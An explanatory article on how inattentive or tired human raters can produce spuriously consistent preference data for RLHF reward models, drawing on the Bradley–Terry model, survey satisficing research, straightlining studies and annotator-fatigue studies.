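# Spurious consistency in preference ratings from tired or inattentive raters

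## What do raters do, and what does a reward model learn from their choices?

Spurious consistency is regularity in a person's choices that comes from an easy rule and not from the preference that researchers wanted to measure. It matters in the training of AI chatbots, where companies pay people, called raters, annotators or labelers, to compare a model's responses and then train the model on the comparisons. Some tired, hurried or bored raters choose at random. Others use a shortcut, such as picking the longer response, and their choices can look as consistent as those of someone who weighed every answer.

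A large language model is first trained to predict the next words of a text. Developers usually then adjust it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides into four steps. First, raters rank a model's outputs. Second, where several people judged the same output, the developer combines their rankings. Third, a reward model learns from the results to give any output a score. Fourth, the developer trains the language model to produce outputs that score higher. A related method, direct preference optimization, trains on the raters' choices without a separate reward model, though its standard form uses the same formula for turning choices into scores.

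### The rating task

In the basic task, a rater reads a prompt with two responses, picks one, and moves on to the next pair. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people from Prolific, an online marketplace for paid study participants, worked for about half an hour at $14 an hour. For each pair of responses, they chose one of five answers: either response could be "much better" or "slightly better" than the other, or the two could be "about the same". They could add a note explaining their choice. The prompts came from their own ChatGPT histories, which probably gave them more reason to care about the answers than most raters have.

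Commercial rating can be more elaborate. Schwartz's *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (2026) likens the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers to the thousands of quality raters who help Google test its search results. That article and Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete* both draw on reporting by the news site 404 Media. In Punto Informatico's account, a contractor reads a user's prompt, sums up in one sentence what the user wanted and compares four responses. The contractor then notes at least three ways the responses meet or miss the behaviour OpenAI expects, scores each response from 1 to 7 and justifies the choice in writing. One contractor earned more than 50 dollars an hour. This procedure makes pure guessing harder to hide, but a developer can still use the scores to rank the responses and split the ranking into pairs.

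Some people do this work for many hours a week. A screenwriter in CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* trains chatbots for 30 hours a week, and *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 judgements a week as an illustrative workload for one rater. The time for each task can also shrink. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (casilli.fr, 2025) reproduces a Guardian passage in which a rater of Google's Gemini models says her timer went from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, sometimes more. A contractor in bianet's *Humans in the machine* had a client who cut the time for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. These are individual accounts from people with complaints about the job, and they don't show how common such conditions are. But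 such conditions could turn a conscientious person into an inattentive rater, one who gives a judgement less thought than it needs.

### From choices to scores

A reward model has to produce numbers, and raters supply choices. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces it by way of a hidden strength for each response, of which the raters' choices are a noisy reflection. The chance of choosing A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is written as $e^r$, where $r$ is the response's score, the rule becomes

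$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Only the difference between the two scores affects the result. That difference is the reward margin, and solving for it gives

$$r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

which is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater chooses A.

If raters choose A half the time, the odds are 1 to 1 and the margin, which is the natural logarithm of the odds, is 0. If they choose A 73% of the time, the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, and the margin is 1.0. At 95%, the odds are 19 to 1 and the margin is 2.9. Near the top of the range, small gains in steadiness increase the margin a lot. The 22 points from 73% to 95% add almost 2, and the next four points, up to 99%, add another 1.7.

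However, developers rarely have a percentage to put into the formula. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that real preference datasets typically contain a single comparison between any two responses to a prompt, which isn't enough to compute a choice rate. The method works because the reward model is a neural network, which scores every response with the same parameters. Training adjusts those parameters so that the formula gives a high probability to the choices raters made, and this pools the evidence from similar pairs. Suppose that in thousands of pairs the only clear difference is that one response is more polite, and that raters choose the polite one 95% of the time. The network can then learn a margin of about 2.9 for politeness, even though no pair appeared more than once.

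### Why steadier choices give larger margins

The scores have no unit of their own. Adding 10 to every score leaves every choice probability as it was, so Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, a point that *ResponseRank* (2025) carries over from classical statistics to reward models. They have no natural size either. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, treat a rater's impression of a response as its reward plus random noise, and suppose that the rater picks whichever response makes the better impression on that occasion. If $q$ is the size of the noise, the formula becomes

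$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)/q}}$$

Doubling both the rewards and the noise leaves the probability of each choice unchanged, so raters' choices reveal the reward gap only relative to the noise. The standard Bradley–Terry model removes this ambiguity by fixing the noise parameter $q$ at 1, a condition that *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes explicit in a derivation. The model therefore measures every margin in units of the noise in raters' choices.

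Raters who hold the same opinion can therefore produce different margins. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example in which two people value A over B by exactly the same amount, but one is twice as erratic as the other. If the steadier one chooses A 90% of the time, the erratic one chooses it 75% of the time. The margins are 2.2 and 1.1, respectively.

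Some researchers give each rater a separate noise parameter. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), it represents the rater's commitment, from 0 for random labelling to 1 for the ideal. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), it measures "trust/rationality". Both terms imply that steadiness is a merit in a rater.

A large margin is also weak evidence that one response is *much* better than the other. Whitfill and Slocum compare fixing an obvious spelling error with replacing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the improved response in both cases, so both improvements get the same margin. Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would pay for the better response in each of more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than one trained only on choices. Part of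 that advantage is unsurprising, since the better model had trained on the same kind of answer it was predicting, but the argument from the spelling example doesn't depend on the experiment.

### Three kinds of consistency

Writers on preference data use "consistency" for three things, and a rater can have one without the others.

Repeat consistency means making the same choice when the same pair comes up again. Ten participants in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study returned after three days and judged 75 pairs a second time, without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% where the first answer was "much better" and 58.6% where it was "slightly better", though with ten people the difference could be chance. Scores on a numerical scale can vary more. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine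 Preferences*, looked for conflicting ratings in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of AI responses. One rater had scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. This example is extreme, but most widely used datasets could not reveal even mild inconsistency, because the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

Agreement between raters means that different people make the same choices. *DMoERM* (2024) gives 60 to 75% as the general range, based on work from 2019 to 2023. Better instructions can raise it. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images as well as text, improved instructions raised the rate at which three experts avoided disagreement from 0.63 to 0.75. Low agreement does not show that anybody was careless. Suppose three quarters of the raters prefer brief answers and always choose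 them, while the rest prefer full answers and always choose those. The pooled choice rate is 75% and the margin is 1.1, the same as for the erratic rater above, although every rater in this group is consistent. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) makes a similar, general objection that a single Bradley–Terry fit treats real differences between people as noise around one shared ranking.

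Pattern consistency means following one rule across different pairs, such as always choosing the response that cites sources or the one that sounds more confident. It has the most influence on a reward model's margins, because training pools similar pairs and few pairs repeat. The rule may express something the rater values. Ghafouri and colleagues treat coherent answers across related items as one sign of a genuine preference. They also warn that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can be highly reliable on repeated items and still measure something other than what the developer intended.

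Choice consistency covers both repeat consistency and pattern consistency. It is a property of a single rater, while agreement is a property of a group.

### From steadiness to preference

A rater's steady choices suggest a clear or strong preference, as long as those choices come from a valuation of the responses plus random noise. In the Bradley–Terry model, choices are noisiest when two responses are nearly equal in value, as *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) notes, so steady choices point to a wide gap in value.

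The inference is also convenient, because preference questions have no answer key. Liu and colleagues examined four preference datasets and found that on three of them an expert would have to check between 100 and 500 of a rater's judgements to tell a committed rater from a slack one. For someone who produces 1,000 a week, that is hopeless. Showing raters some of their own earlier pairs again costs much less. To interpret the result, Liu and colleagues suppose that a rater gives proper attention to a share $\eta$ of the pairs and tosses a coin on the rest. Even an attentive rater wavers a little, by an amount $\delta$. The chance that two answers to the same pair match is then

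$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

Under this formula, a rater who never pays attention matches half the time, and one who always pays attention and never wavers matches every time. A low match rate is hard to interpret because either inattention or wavering could produce it. The 68% in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study would fit equally well with raters who paid attention to every pair but wavered a good deal, or with raters who paid attention to 36% of the pairs and never wavered on those (roughly, since the study's scale allowed ties). A perfect match rate looks unambiguous only because the formula leaves out raters who are inattentive but steady.

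Researchers do act on the inference. After the repeat test, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* built its reward model from the 291 pairs with a "much better" verdict, on the ground that these gave a clearer and more consistent signal. That may well have been sensible for people judging answers to their own questions, but it would be less so for raters whose firm verdicts came from habit. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) disputes the underlying assumption that every label is a noisy sample of one stable preference, so that errors cancel as labels accumulate. Errors that lean in the same direction do not cancel, and this holds for any habit that pushes choices one way. The paper itself deals with raters under prolonged stress, and it offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but no data of its own.

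Suppose two raters choose between responses without reading them. One tosses a coin for each pair, and the other always picks the longer response. If they rate the same pairs again, the coin-tosser will repeat about half of her choices and the other rater will repeat all of his. The repeat check that Liu and colleagues propose would therefore put her commitment at zero and his at the maximum. Now suppose a careful rater reads everything and happens to prefer the longer response in 65% of pairs. The coin-tosser will agree with the careful rater about half the time, while the rater who goes by length will agree 65% of the time, well within the range that *DMoERM* gives for ordinary raters.

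The rater who follows a fixed rule is a clear example of spurious consistency. Survey researchers have a theory of why someone who wants to save effort might settle on a rule instead of flipping a coin. They call it satisficing, which means giving an answer that is good enough to get by, with less thought than the question needs. The size of the margin that a reward model learns from either rater's choices depends on how many careful raters contribute to the same dataset.

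## Why would an inattentive rater be consistent and not random?

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" to describe how people stop searching once they find a good enough option, because finding the best one would take too much effort. Jon Krosnick, a psychologist who studies survey methods, applied the idea to questionnaires in 1991. In *Survey Research*, Krosnick (1999) restated the theory and reviewed decades of related studies.

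### How people answer with less effort

Krosnick calls answering with full effort "optimizing", and it takes four steps. The respondent works out what the question means, searches her memory for relevant information, combines what she finds into one judgement, and picks the answer option that fits it best. A rater who compares two AI responses has similar work to do. If a user has asked whether two medicines are safe to take together, the rater has to work out what the user needs to know, read both responses, recall or look up the facts, weigh a mistake in one response against a muddled explanation in the other, and choose a rating.

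Satisficing can be weak or strong. In weak satisficing, people go through all four steps but do each one less carefully. The rater skims the responses and checks one claim about the medicines instead of five. In strong satisficing, people skip the memory search and the judgement. They read the question superficially and choose an answer that will look reasonable to whoever asked.

The main reason to expect consistency is Krosnick's account of how satisficers choose an answer. A strong satisficer may look in the question's wording for a cue to an answer that is easy to pick and, if necessary, defend. If there is no cue, they may pick arbitrarily. A cue that works on one question will often work on the next, so a rater who relies on it gives consistent answers without having weighed anything.

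Krosnick was writing about surveys, but his point probably also applies to comparing two AI responses. If one is longer, has more headings or sounds more confident, a rater can pick it and give a supervisor a reason, such as "the longer one covered more", which they couldn't do after tossing a coin. A requirement to give written reasons, like OpenAI's, could even make a rater who wants to save effort more likely to settle on a rule that is easy to put into words.

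According to Krosnick, satisficing is more likely when the task is difficult and when people have low ability or low motivation. Confusing questions, facts that are hard to recall, a fast pace and distractions all make a task harder. Ability means skill at complicated thinking, practice in thinking about the topic, and having an opinion ready. Motivation depends on whether people enjoy thinking, care about the topic and believe their answers will be useful, and fatigue lowers it.

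Rating work can meet all three conditions at once. The Gemini rater who spoke to the Guardian had their time limit halved, which makes the task harder. A rater who judges code without being able to write it lacks ability. A rater who doubts that anyone uses the ratings has little motivation.

The three conditions help predict whether someone will satisfice, but they are much less useful for predicting which easy answer the person will choose. That choice matters more for a reward model, and it depends largely on what the question offers.

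### Which easy answers people choose

An inattentive rater might choose at random, which Krosnick lists as the extreme case, but people tend to favor one answer even when they are guessing. In one kind of experiment, researchers gave people the options "agree" and "disagree" without a question and told them to guess which answer the experimenter was imagining. They guessed "agree" much more often than "disagree". People who say they are guessing on a true/false test also choose "true" more often than "false".

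Other people follow a fixed pattern that depends on the layout of the questionnaire and not on the content of the questions. The best-known pattern is straightlining, or giving the same answer to every item in a set. For example, a person asked to rate the importance of equality, freedom and happiness can rate them all very important.

Choosing the first acceptable option is another fixed pattern. People reading a list tend to look for reasons in favour of each option, and since most survey options are reasonable, they soon find an acceptable one and can stop. When an interviewer reads the list aloud, the last options have the advantage because they are freshest in memory. Krosnick sorted earlier studies, whose results had seemed inconsistent, by whether people saw or heard the options. For questions that ask people to choose among separate categories, every visual study with an order effect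 found that it favoured early options. Nearly all the studies with spoken options found that it favoured late ones. The effects were also stronger among people with weaker cognitive skills, as the theory predicts. However, one study found that they were no stronger among people who cared less about the topic or were less certain of their opinions, which is a problem for the theory because such people should have less motivation to think.

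A third fixed pattern, and the one with the most evidence, is agreeing with whatever the question asserts. Across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. In seven studies, an average of 22% agreed with both a statement and its opposite, while 10% disagreed with both. Krosnick estimates the overall effect at about 10 percentage points.

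He also gives figures for how stable this habit of agreeing is, regardless of what the questions ask. The correlation between a person's tendency to agree at two different times is about 0.75 when they are a month apart, 0.67 at four months and 0.35 at four years. Part of the habit is shorter-lived, since people agree to a more similar degree on questions that are close together in a questionnaire. A researcher who measured only how steady these answers were could easily conclude that they reflected settled opinions.

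Some psychologists attribute the tendency to agree to an agreeable personality, and some sociologists attribute it to deference towards researchers of higher status. Krosnick argues that satisficing fits more of the evidence, because agreeing is more common when questions are hard, among people with weaker cognitive skills, and after people have become tired. He acknowledges that people who care little about a topic are no more likely to agree, which counts against satisficing, his own theory. All three explanations predict consistent answers that don't depend on the content, so the dispute matters less here than it does in psychology.

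The remaining possibility is that an inattentive rater follows a cue in the content, such as a familiar name, a stereotype or the length of a response. This regularity is harder to see. A rater who always picks the longer response will choose A on some pairs and B on others, so a list of his answers will look as varied as a careful rater's. The pattern appears only when someone compares his choices with the lengths of the responses.

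### What changes when there are only two options

Comparing two responses rules out some of these habits. The rater has no statement to agree with and can't straightline in the usual way unless the rating scale has an option such as "about the same". Krosnick reports that ranking items against one another gives more reliable data than rating them one by one, and that ratings became as valid as rankings once researchers removed the straightliners. Choosing between two responses is a way of ranking them, so it should share some of that advantage.

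That leaves three ways to save effort on a pair: toss a coin, always pick the same side, or follow a cue in the content. If the developer shuffles which response appears on the left, always picking the same side has the same effect on the reward model as tossing a coin, because the model sees only the text and the choice, and the side is unrelated to the text. Shuffling doesn't affect a rater who picks the longer response, because length doesn't depend on the side. With shuffling, only following a cue gives the reward model a pattern it can learn.

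### How careless answers change measured reliability

Survey researchers seldom ask the same question twice. Instead they ask several related questions and check how closely the answers go together, which is internal consistency. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For a set of $k$ questions it can be written as

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,c}{v+(k-1)\,c}$$

where $v$ is the average variance of the answers to a question, a measure of how much people differ on it, and $c$ is the average covariance between two questions, a measure of how far people who score high on one also score high on the other. If the answers to different questions are unrelated, $c$ is 0 and so is alpha. If everybody gives the same answer to every question but people differ from one another, $c$ equals $v$ and alpha is 1.

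Suppose a survey has five questions with answers from 1 to 5, and attentive people have an average answer of 3, a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.3. Alpha is then 1.5 divided by 2.2, or 0.68. Now let a share $p$ of the respondents be careless throughout. If their average answer differs from that of the attentive people by $d$ on every question, the variance and covariance for the whole group are

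$$v = (1-p)\,v_a + p\,v_c + p(1-p)\,d^2$$

$$c = (1-p)\,c_a + p\,c_c + p(1-p)\,d^2$$

with the subscript $a$ for attentive people and $c$ for careless ones. The last term is there because a gap between two groups makes answers look related, even if they are unrelated within each group.

Careless respondents can raise or lower alpha, depending on how they answer. If 10% of respondents straightline, each repeating one number picked at random from 1 to 5, their variance and covariance are both 2. This raises the whole group's variance to 1.1, its covariance to 0.47, and alpha to 0.79. If they instead pick a new number at random for every question, their variance is still 2 but their covariance is 0, and alpha falls to 0.62. The table adds three less obvious cases.

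| What the respondents do | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|
| Everyone is attentive | 0.68 |
| 10% repeat one randomly chosen number | 0.79 |
| 10% answer every question at random | 0.62 |
| 10% answer every question at random, and attentive people average 1.5 instead of 3 | 0.74 |
| 10% repeat one randomly chosen number, and two of the five questions have reversed wording | 0.57 |
| 10% all choose the midpoint, 3, on every question | 0.68 |

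Random answers raise alpha when attentive people mostly answer near one end of the scale, as they might on questions about a rare illness. If random answerers average 3 on every question and the rest average 1.5, the random answerers tend to score higher on all of them, which looks like agreement between the questions.

Reversed wording makes straightlining lower alpha instead of raising it. Researchers often include pairs such as "I sleep well" and "I sleep badly" and reverse-code the second kind, meaning they flip its scores before the analysis. Someone who answers 5 to everything then gets a 5 on one question and a 1 on the other, which counts as a contradiction.

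In the last row, the careless people are as uniform as they could be, and alpha doesn't change. Alpha measures whether differences *between people* persist from question to question, and people who all follow the same rule don't differ from one another. A shared habit can therefore be perfectly steady without affecting alpha. This limits what we can learn about raters from the survey evidence, and it means that a normal alpha doesn't show that people were paying attention.

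### What happens in real surveys

Hamby and Taylor (2016), in *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures*, studied university students and paid respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They randomly assigned people to survey formats that presumably differed in difficulty. They predicted that satisficing would raise internal consistency. They also predicted higher correlations between scales, both those that measure the same thing and those that measure different things, where a high correlation is a bad sign. People who satisficed did give more internally consistent answers.

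The study randomly assigned people to formats but not to satisficing, so the link between satisficing and internal consistency is a correlation. People who satisfice could differ from others in ways that also affect their answers.

Skogen, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Straightlining prevalence across domains of social media use*, show the size of the effect more clearly, though their study is also correlational. In the LifeOnSoMe survey, 3,285 senior high school students in Bergen, Norway, answered 64 questions about social media, each with five options. Skogen and colleagues counted 177 students (5.4%) as straightliners because they gave the same answer at least 16 times in a row. Half of these students had a run of 24 or more, while the typical longest run among the other students was 7.

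Alpha was higher among the straightliners on all six topics in the analysis. On five questions about negative acts and exclusion, it was 0.99 among straightliners and 0.79 among the rest. On three questions about worries over social media, the figures were 0.90 and 0.64. Some of this gap comes from the selection itself, because a group picked for giving identical answers is bound to have a high alpha. Only one respondent in twenty straightlined, so removing the straightliners had a negligible effect on alpha for the whole sample, changing it by 0.015 on average and by 0.05 at most.

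Among girls, the link between feeling that they used social media too much and symptoms of anxiety was about three times as strong for straightliners as for the others (standardized coefficients of 0.38 and 0.12). Two scales can seem closely related just because the same people give high or low answers on both. But only 54 of the straightliners were girls, and the boys showed no such pattern for anxiety, so this is weak evidence.

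In a survey with reverse-coded questions, careless answers can instead lower measured consistency. Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, gave 1,112 Turkish university students a 36-item questionnaire about sustainable development and added an item that told them to select "Neutral". The 126 who chose something else, 11.3% of the sample, counted as careless. Removing them raised the questionnaire's alpha from 0.891 to 0.918. The gains came from the two parts that included reverse-coded items, where alpha rose by 0.073 and 0.059. In the part without such items, alpha barely changed, falling by 0.005.

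Of the 126 students in this study who failed the attention check, 63 chose "Agree", 59 chose "Strongly agree", and only four chose either of the options for disagreeing. If they had been answering at random, about half of the wrong answers should have been on the disagreeing side. This is good evidence that most of the inattentive students the check caught were following a rule, although this kind of check can't catch people whose rule is to choose "Neutral" every time.

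The same 126 students also had longer runs of identical answers than the attentive students, averaging 15 against 9, but their answers to odd-numbered and even-numbered questions on the sustainability scale matched less well. The mismatch arose because a steady habit of agreeing produces contradictions when reversed items are scored. A check for inconsistency detects a rater who follows a fixed rule only when the test includes items on which the rule gives the wrong answer.

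Other studies fit this picture. *Comparing Health Survey Data Cost and Quality*, an observational study, compared Mechanical Turk with KnowledgePanel, a panel run by the polling company Ipsos. When researchers removed the Mechanical Turk respondents who claimed to have medical conditions that don't exist, straightlining became less common and internal consistency improved, especially on a four-item sleep scale with reverse-coded questions. In *Data Quality and Study Compliance Among College Students Across 2 Recruitment Sources*, screening out people who satisficed made some correlations stronger and others weaker. One suggested reason is that the effect depends on whether honest answers cluster near the end of the scale, as they do on questions about suicidal thoughts. The same mechanism produces the 0.74 in the table.

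Experiments that assign the format of a survey give stronger evidence about cause and effect, but their results don't always match the simplest prediction. *Presenting Survey Items One at a Time Compared to All at Once* reports an experiment that randomly assigned internet volunteers to see the 30 items of a questionnaire about moral values either together or one by one. More than 11,000 people completed it. Average alpha was slightly lower when people saw the items together (0.679 against 0.705), even though one might expect a block of similar questions to encourage straightlining and so raise alpha. The volunteers could have straightlined very little, or other kinds of carelessness could have outweighed the straightlining. An experiment on format alone can't separate these explanations.

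### When identical answers are accurate

Identical answers may also be accurate. If a student has never been bullied online, the accurate answer to five questions about being bullied online is "never" five times. Researchers write related questions because they expect related answers, so a good questionnaire should produce some straightlining. Skogen and colleagues accept that they could not tell valid straightlining from careless straightlining, and that some of their 177 students may have been answering honestly. They cite an earlier study in which up to 40% of participants showed some straightlining, but only about 2% did so in a way that seemed implausible.

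The objection weakens the case for treating every straightliner as careless, and it makes the prevalence figures hard to interpret. It is weaker when the questions cover different subjects, as in the 64 varied statements that Skogen and colleagues checked for long runs of identical answers, because an honest person then has less reason to keep giving the same answer. It doesn't apply to someone who agrees both that she enjoys socializing and that she doesn't.

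Speed is also an unreliable sign of carelessness. In the comparison of the two health surveys, KnowledgePanel respondents took just over half as long as those on Mechanical Turk, yet they straightlined less and gave more consistent answers. People with settled views can answer quickly and well. Removing everyone who looks careless may also distort a sample if attentive and inattentive people differ in the opinions the survey is meant to measure.

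The same objection applies to raters. A rater who picks the longer response nine times out of ten might be ignoring the content, or might have been given nine pairs in which the longer response was better. We can't tell which from the choices alone. Like the reversed survey question, a pair in which the longer response is worse would help distinguish the two.

### Answers that follow a stereotype

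The survey research that comes closest to a rater's shortcut is about stereotypes. Miura and Kobayashi (2016, *Survey Satisficing Inflates Stereotypical Responses in Online Experiment*) asked people for their impressions of an immigrant after they had read a short description of the person's nationality and some personality traits, which could contradict the stereotype of that nationality. To find the satisficers, the researchers used an instructional manipulation check, a question containing an instruction that people miss if they skim.

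In two experiments that largely supported the prediction, satisficers interpreted the traits in line with the national stereotype, even when the traits contradicted it. They also spent less time reading the description. Nationality is quick to read and suggests a whole set of answers, while the traits have to be read and weighed. Length offers raters a similar shortcut, because they can see at a glance which response is longer but have to read both to find out which is more accurate. In both cases the pattern in the answers comes from the material, not the page layout, so the answers can look like the result of thought.

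Miura and Kobayashi controlled what people read but not who satisficed, so the people who failed the attention check might have held stronger stereotypes to begin with. In that case, their answers would express a real opinion. But repeating the check, to alert satisficers to their own inattention, corrected their shallow reading of the description. A warning to pay attention shouldn't have had that effect on people who were reporting a firm prejudice. The result also suggests that the same person can move in and out of satisficing during a task.

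## Does fatigue make raters noisier or more rule-bound?

Under Krosnick's theory, a tired rater is more likely to satisfice. She could do so by picking at random or by relying on an easy cue, which would affect a reward model differently. If fatigue adds noise, her choices move towards 50–50 on every kind of pair and all her margins shrink. If fatigue makes her more rule-bound, she stops weighing whatever takes effort to judge and relies on what she can see at a glance, so some margins shrink while others grow.

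In a hypothetical example, a rested rater's log-odds of choosing a response rise by 2 if it is clearly more accurate and by 0.5 if it is clearly longer. Fatigue that only adds noise might halve both effects. Fatigue that makes her rule-bound might lower the effect of accuracy to 0.2 and raise the effect of length to 2.5.

| How response A differs from B | Rested rater picks A | Noisier rater picks A | Rule-bound rater picks A |
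|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate, same length | 88% | 73% | 55% |
| Longer, equally accurate | 62% | 56% | 92% |
| More accurate but shorter | 82% | 68% | 9% |

On a repeat check, a noisier rater would look less consistent than she did when rested, while a rule-bound rater would look more consistent on pairs where the lengths differ. Agreement with other raters is a poor guide because both noise and individual habits lower it, while a habit that everyone shares raises it.

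Few studies have recorded raters' repeat choices, or their choices on pairs like those in the last row, as the raters tired. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from agreement, speed, runs of identical answers, or the features that predict choices early and late in a task.

### Three annotators over ten weeks

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, recorded the time of every label in a project to classify 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana. Three students who were native speakers labelled each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training round, each student labelled seven batches of 500 tweets at their own pace, without seeing the others' labels.

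Agreement, measured with a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. This kappa is 0 if annotators agree only as often as they would by picking among the five labels at random, and 1 if they always agree. Two annotators gave the same label to about 94% of the tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last. The steepest fall in kappa, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches.

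Over the same period, the average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. The increase was clear for two of the three annotators. Those two also produced more runs of five or more from the fifth batch on, as agreement dropped. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as "autopilot" labelling. If they are right, the annotators became more rule-bound, and agreement fell because each followed a different habit.

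The runs are weak evidence for that. An average run of 1.8 means that the annotator changed labels after more than half of the tweets, which is a long way from straightlining. Runs also get longer whenever one label becomes more common, even if the annotator reads every tweet. If the tweets come in no particular order and a share $p_i$ of them get label $i$, the average run is about

$$\frac{1}{1-\sum_i p_i^2}$$

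In the finished dataset, 15% of the tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives an average run of 1.6. A mix of 10% positive, 35% negative and 55% neutral gives 1.8. The later batches could have contained more neutral tweets, or the annotators could have started calling more borderline tweets neutral after thinking about them.

Speed didn't predict agreement. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but most of the speed-up came between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. Annotators also spent about as long on tweets they all agreed on as on tweets they all disagreed on.

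The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three people had labelled the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 for the 2,148 tweets whose first and last labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time share a context and similar energy levels. A simpler explanation is that three people who move through hundreds of tweets in step, at 10 or 20 seconds each, may be sitting in the same room and talking, which was possible even though the software hid their labels from one another.

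Timing is also confounded with the stage of the project. The average gap between the first and last label on a tweet was under a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the seventh. Abdulmumin and colleagues link the longer gaps to the university calendar, since the fifth batch coincided with deadlines and tests and the seventh with preparation for end-of-semester exams. Busy students could have given the tweets less thought, or the line they drew between "negative" and "neutral" could have shifted over the weeks.

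Tiredness from long sessions seems unlikely to be the main cause. At nine seconds a tweet, a batch of 500 takes about an hour and a quarter, and the annotators had a month for the last one. Loss of interest in the project is more plausible. None of the three annotators labelled the same tweet twice, so the study can't show whether each became less consistent with their own earlier labels or only agreed less with the others.

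### Drift between sessions

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a smaller study of contrasts such as "rather than" in research papers, did include hidden repeats. Two annotators each saw 80 items a second time without being told, and one gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. The share of items they labelled "annoying" didn't climb steadily as they worked, which it might have done if tiredness had made them irritable. One annotator's share was flat after the first fifth of the items. The other's was flat within each of two batches but jumped between them, from 5.6% to 10.0% of the items from 2026 papers.

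The annotator labelled the batches on different days, and the second came after the researchers had analysed the first, which might have changed what the annotator noticed. Either way, the annotator's standard changed between sessions rather than during them. Two annotators are too few for a general conclusion, but the pattern illustrates that a change over time need not come from fatigue.

The items a rater has just seen can also shift her judgement. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported that, after several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to give the next ones lower subjectivity scores than they otherwise might have. Similarly, a rater who has just read five bad responses may be generous to a mediocre one, even if she isn't tired.

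Researchers who check for fatigue in comparisons of AI-written text often look at speed. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people compared 60 pairs of stories, and their median time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. At those rates, the whole task would take about two to seven hours. The researchers kept the data of one very fast annotator, partly because this person was an English major and professional reader and partly because their pace was steady. Leaving this annotator out changed the overall win rates by only 0.2 to 1.9 points.

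Those are fair reasons to think the annotator wasn't choosing at random, but they don't rule out a shortcut. Someone who applies the same easy rule to every pair will also work at a steady pace, and will barely change the overall result if the rule favours the stories most people prefer.

### Workers who settle into a habit early

The largest study of long-term annotators found almost no decline. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, analysed about nine million image annotations that Amazon Mechanical Turk workers produced over three to nine months. The workers wrote short descriptions of images, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked whether other people's questions and answers were right. The study focused on workers who had done at least 100 tasks, which takes five to seven hours.

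The workers' accuracy changed little between the start and end of their time on the job. It went from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions, from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and answers, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking, where accuracy meant agreeing with the majority of three workers. The time they took to check each item fell by about 25%, from 4.5 to 3.4 seconds. A worker's average accuracy over the first five tasks predicted their accuracy at the end with an error of 3.4 percentage points, half the error of assuming that every worker was average.

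Stable accuracy could mean that workers do only as much as they need to get paid. To test this, Hata and colleagues had 1,134 people answer more than 676,000 questions about whether a phrase described part of an image. Some questions had known answers, and workers who scored too low on these risked having their work rejected. The researchers randomly set the pass mark at either 96% or 70%, and let only half the workers see their score.

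Average scores were between 93% and 95% in all four groups, with no significant difference. This suggests workers weren't coasting, since coasting should have lowered scores among those with the 70% pass mark, especially if they could see how much room they had. The 96% pass mark did change who stayed. Of the 267 people who had that mark and could see their score, 200 stopped working once they fell below it.

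Hata and colleagues conclude that people find a strategy in the first few tasks, keep it, and leave if it stops working. This matters more for spurious consistency than the absence of fatigue does. A strategy chosen in the first fifteen minutes could be careful reading or a shortcut, and either would look equally stable months later, so a developer could not detect the shortcut by comparing a rater's late choices with her early ones.

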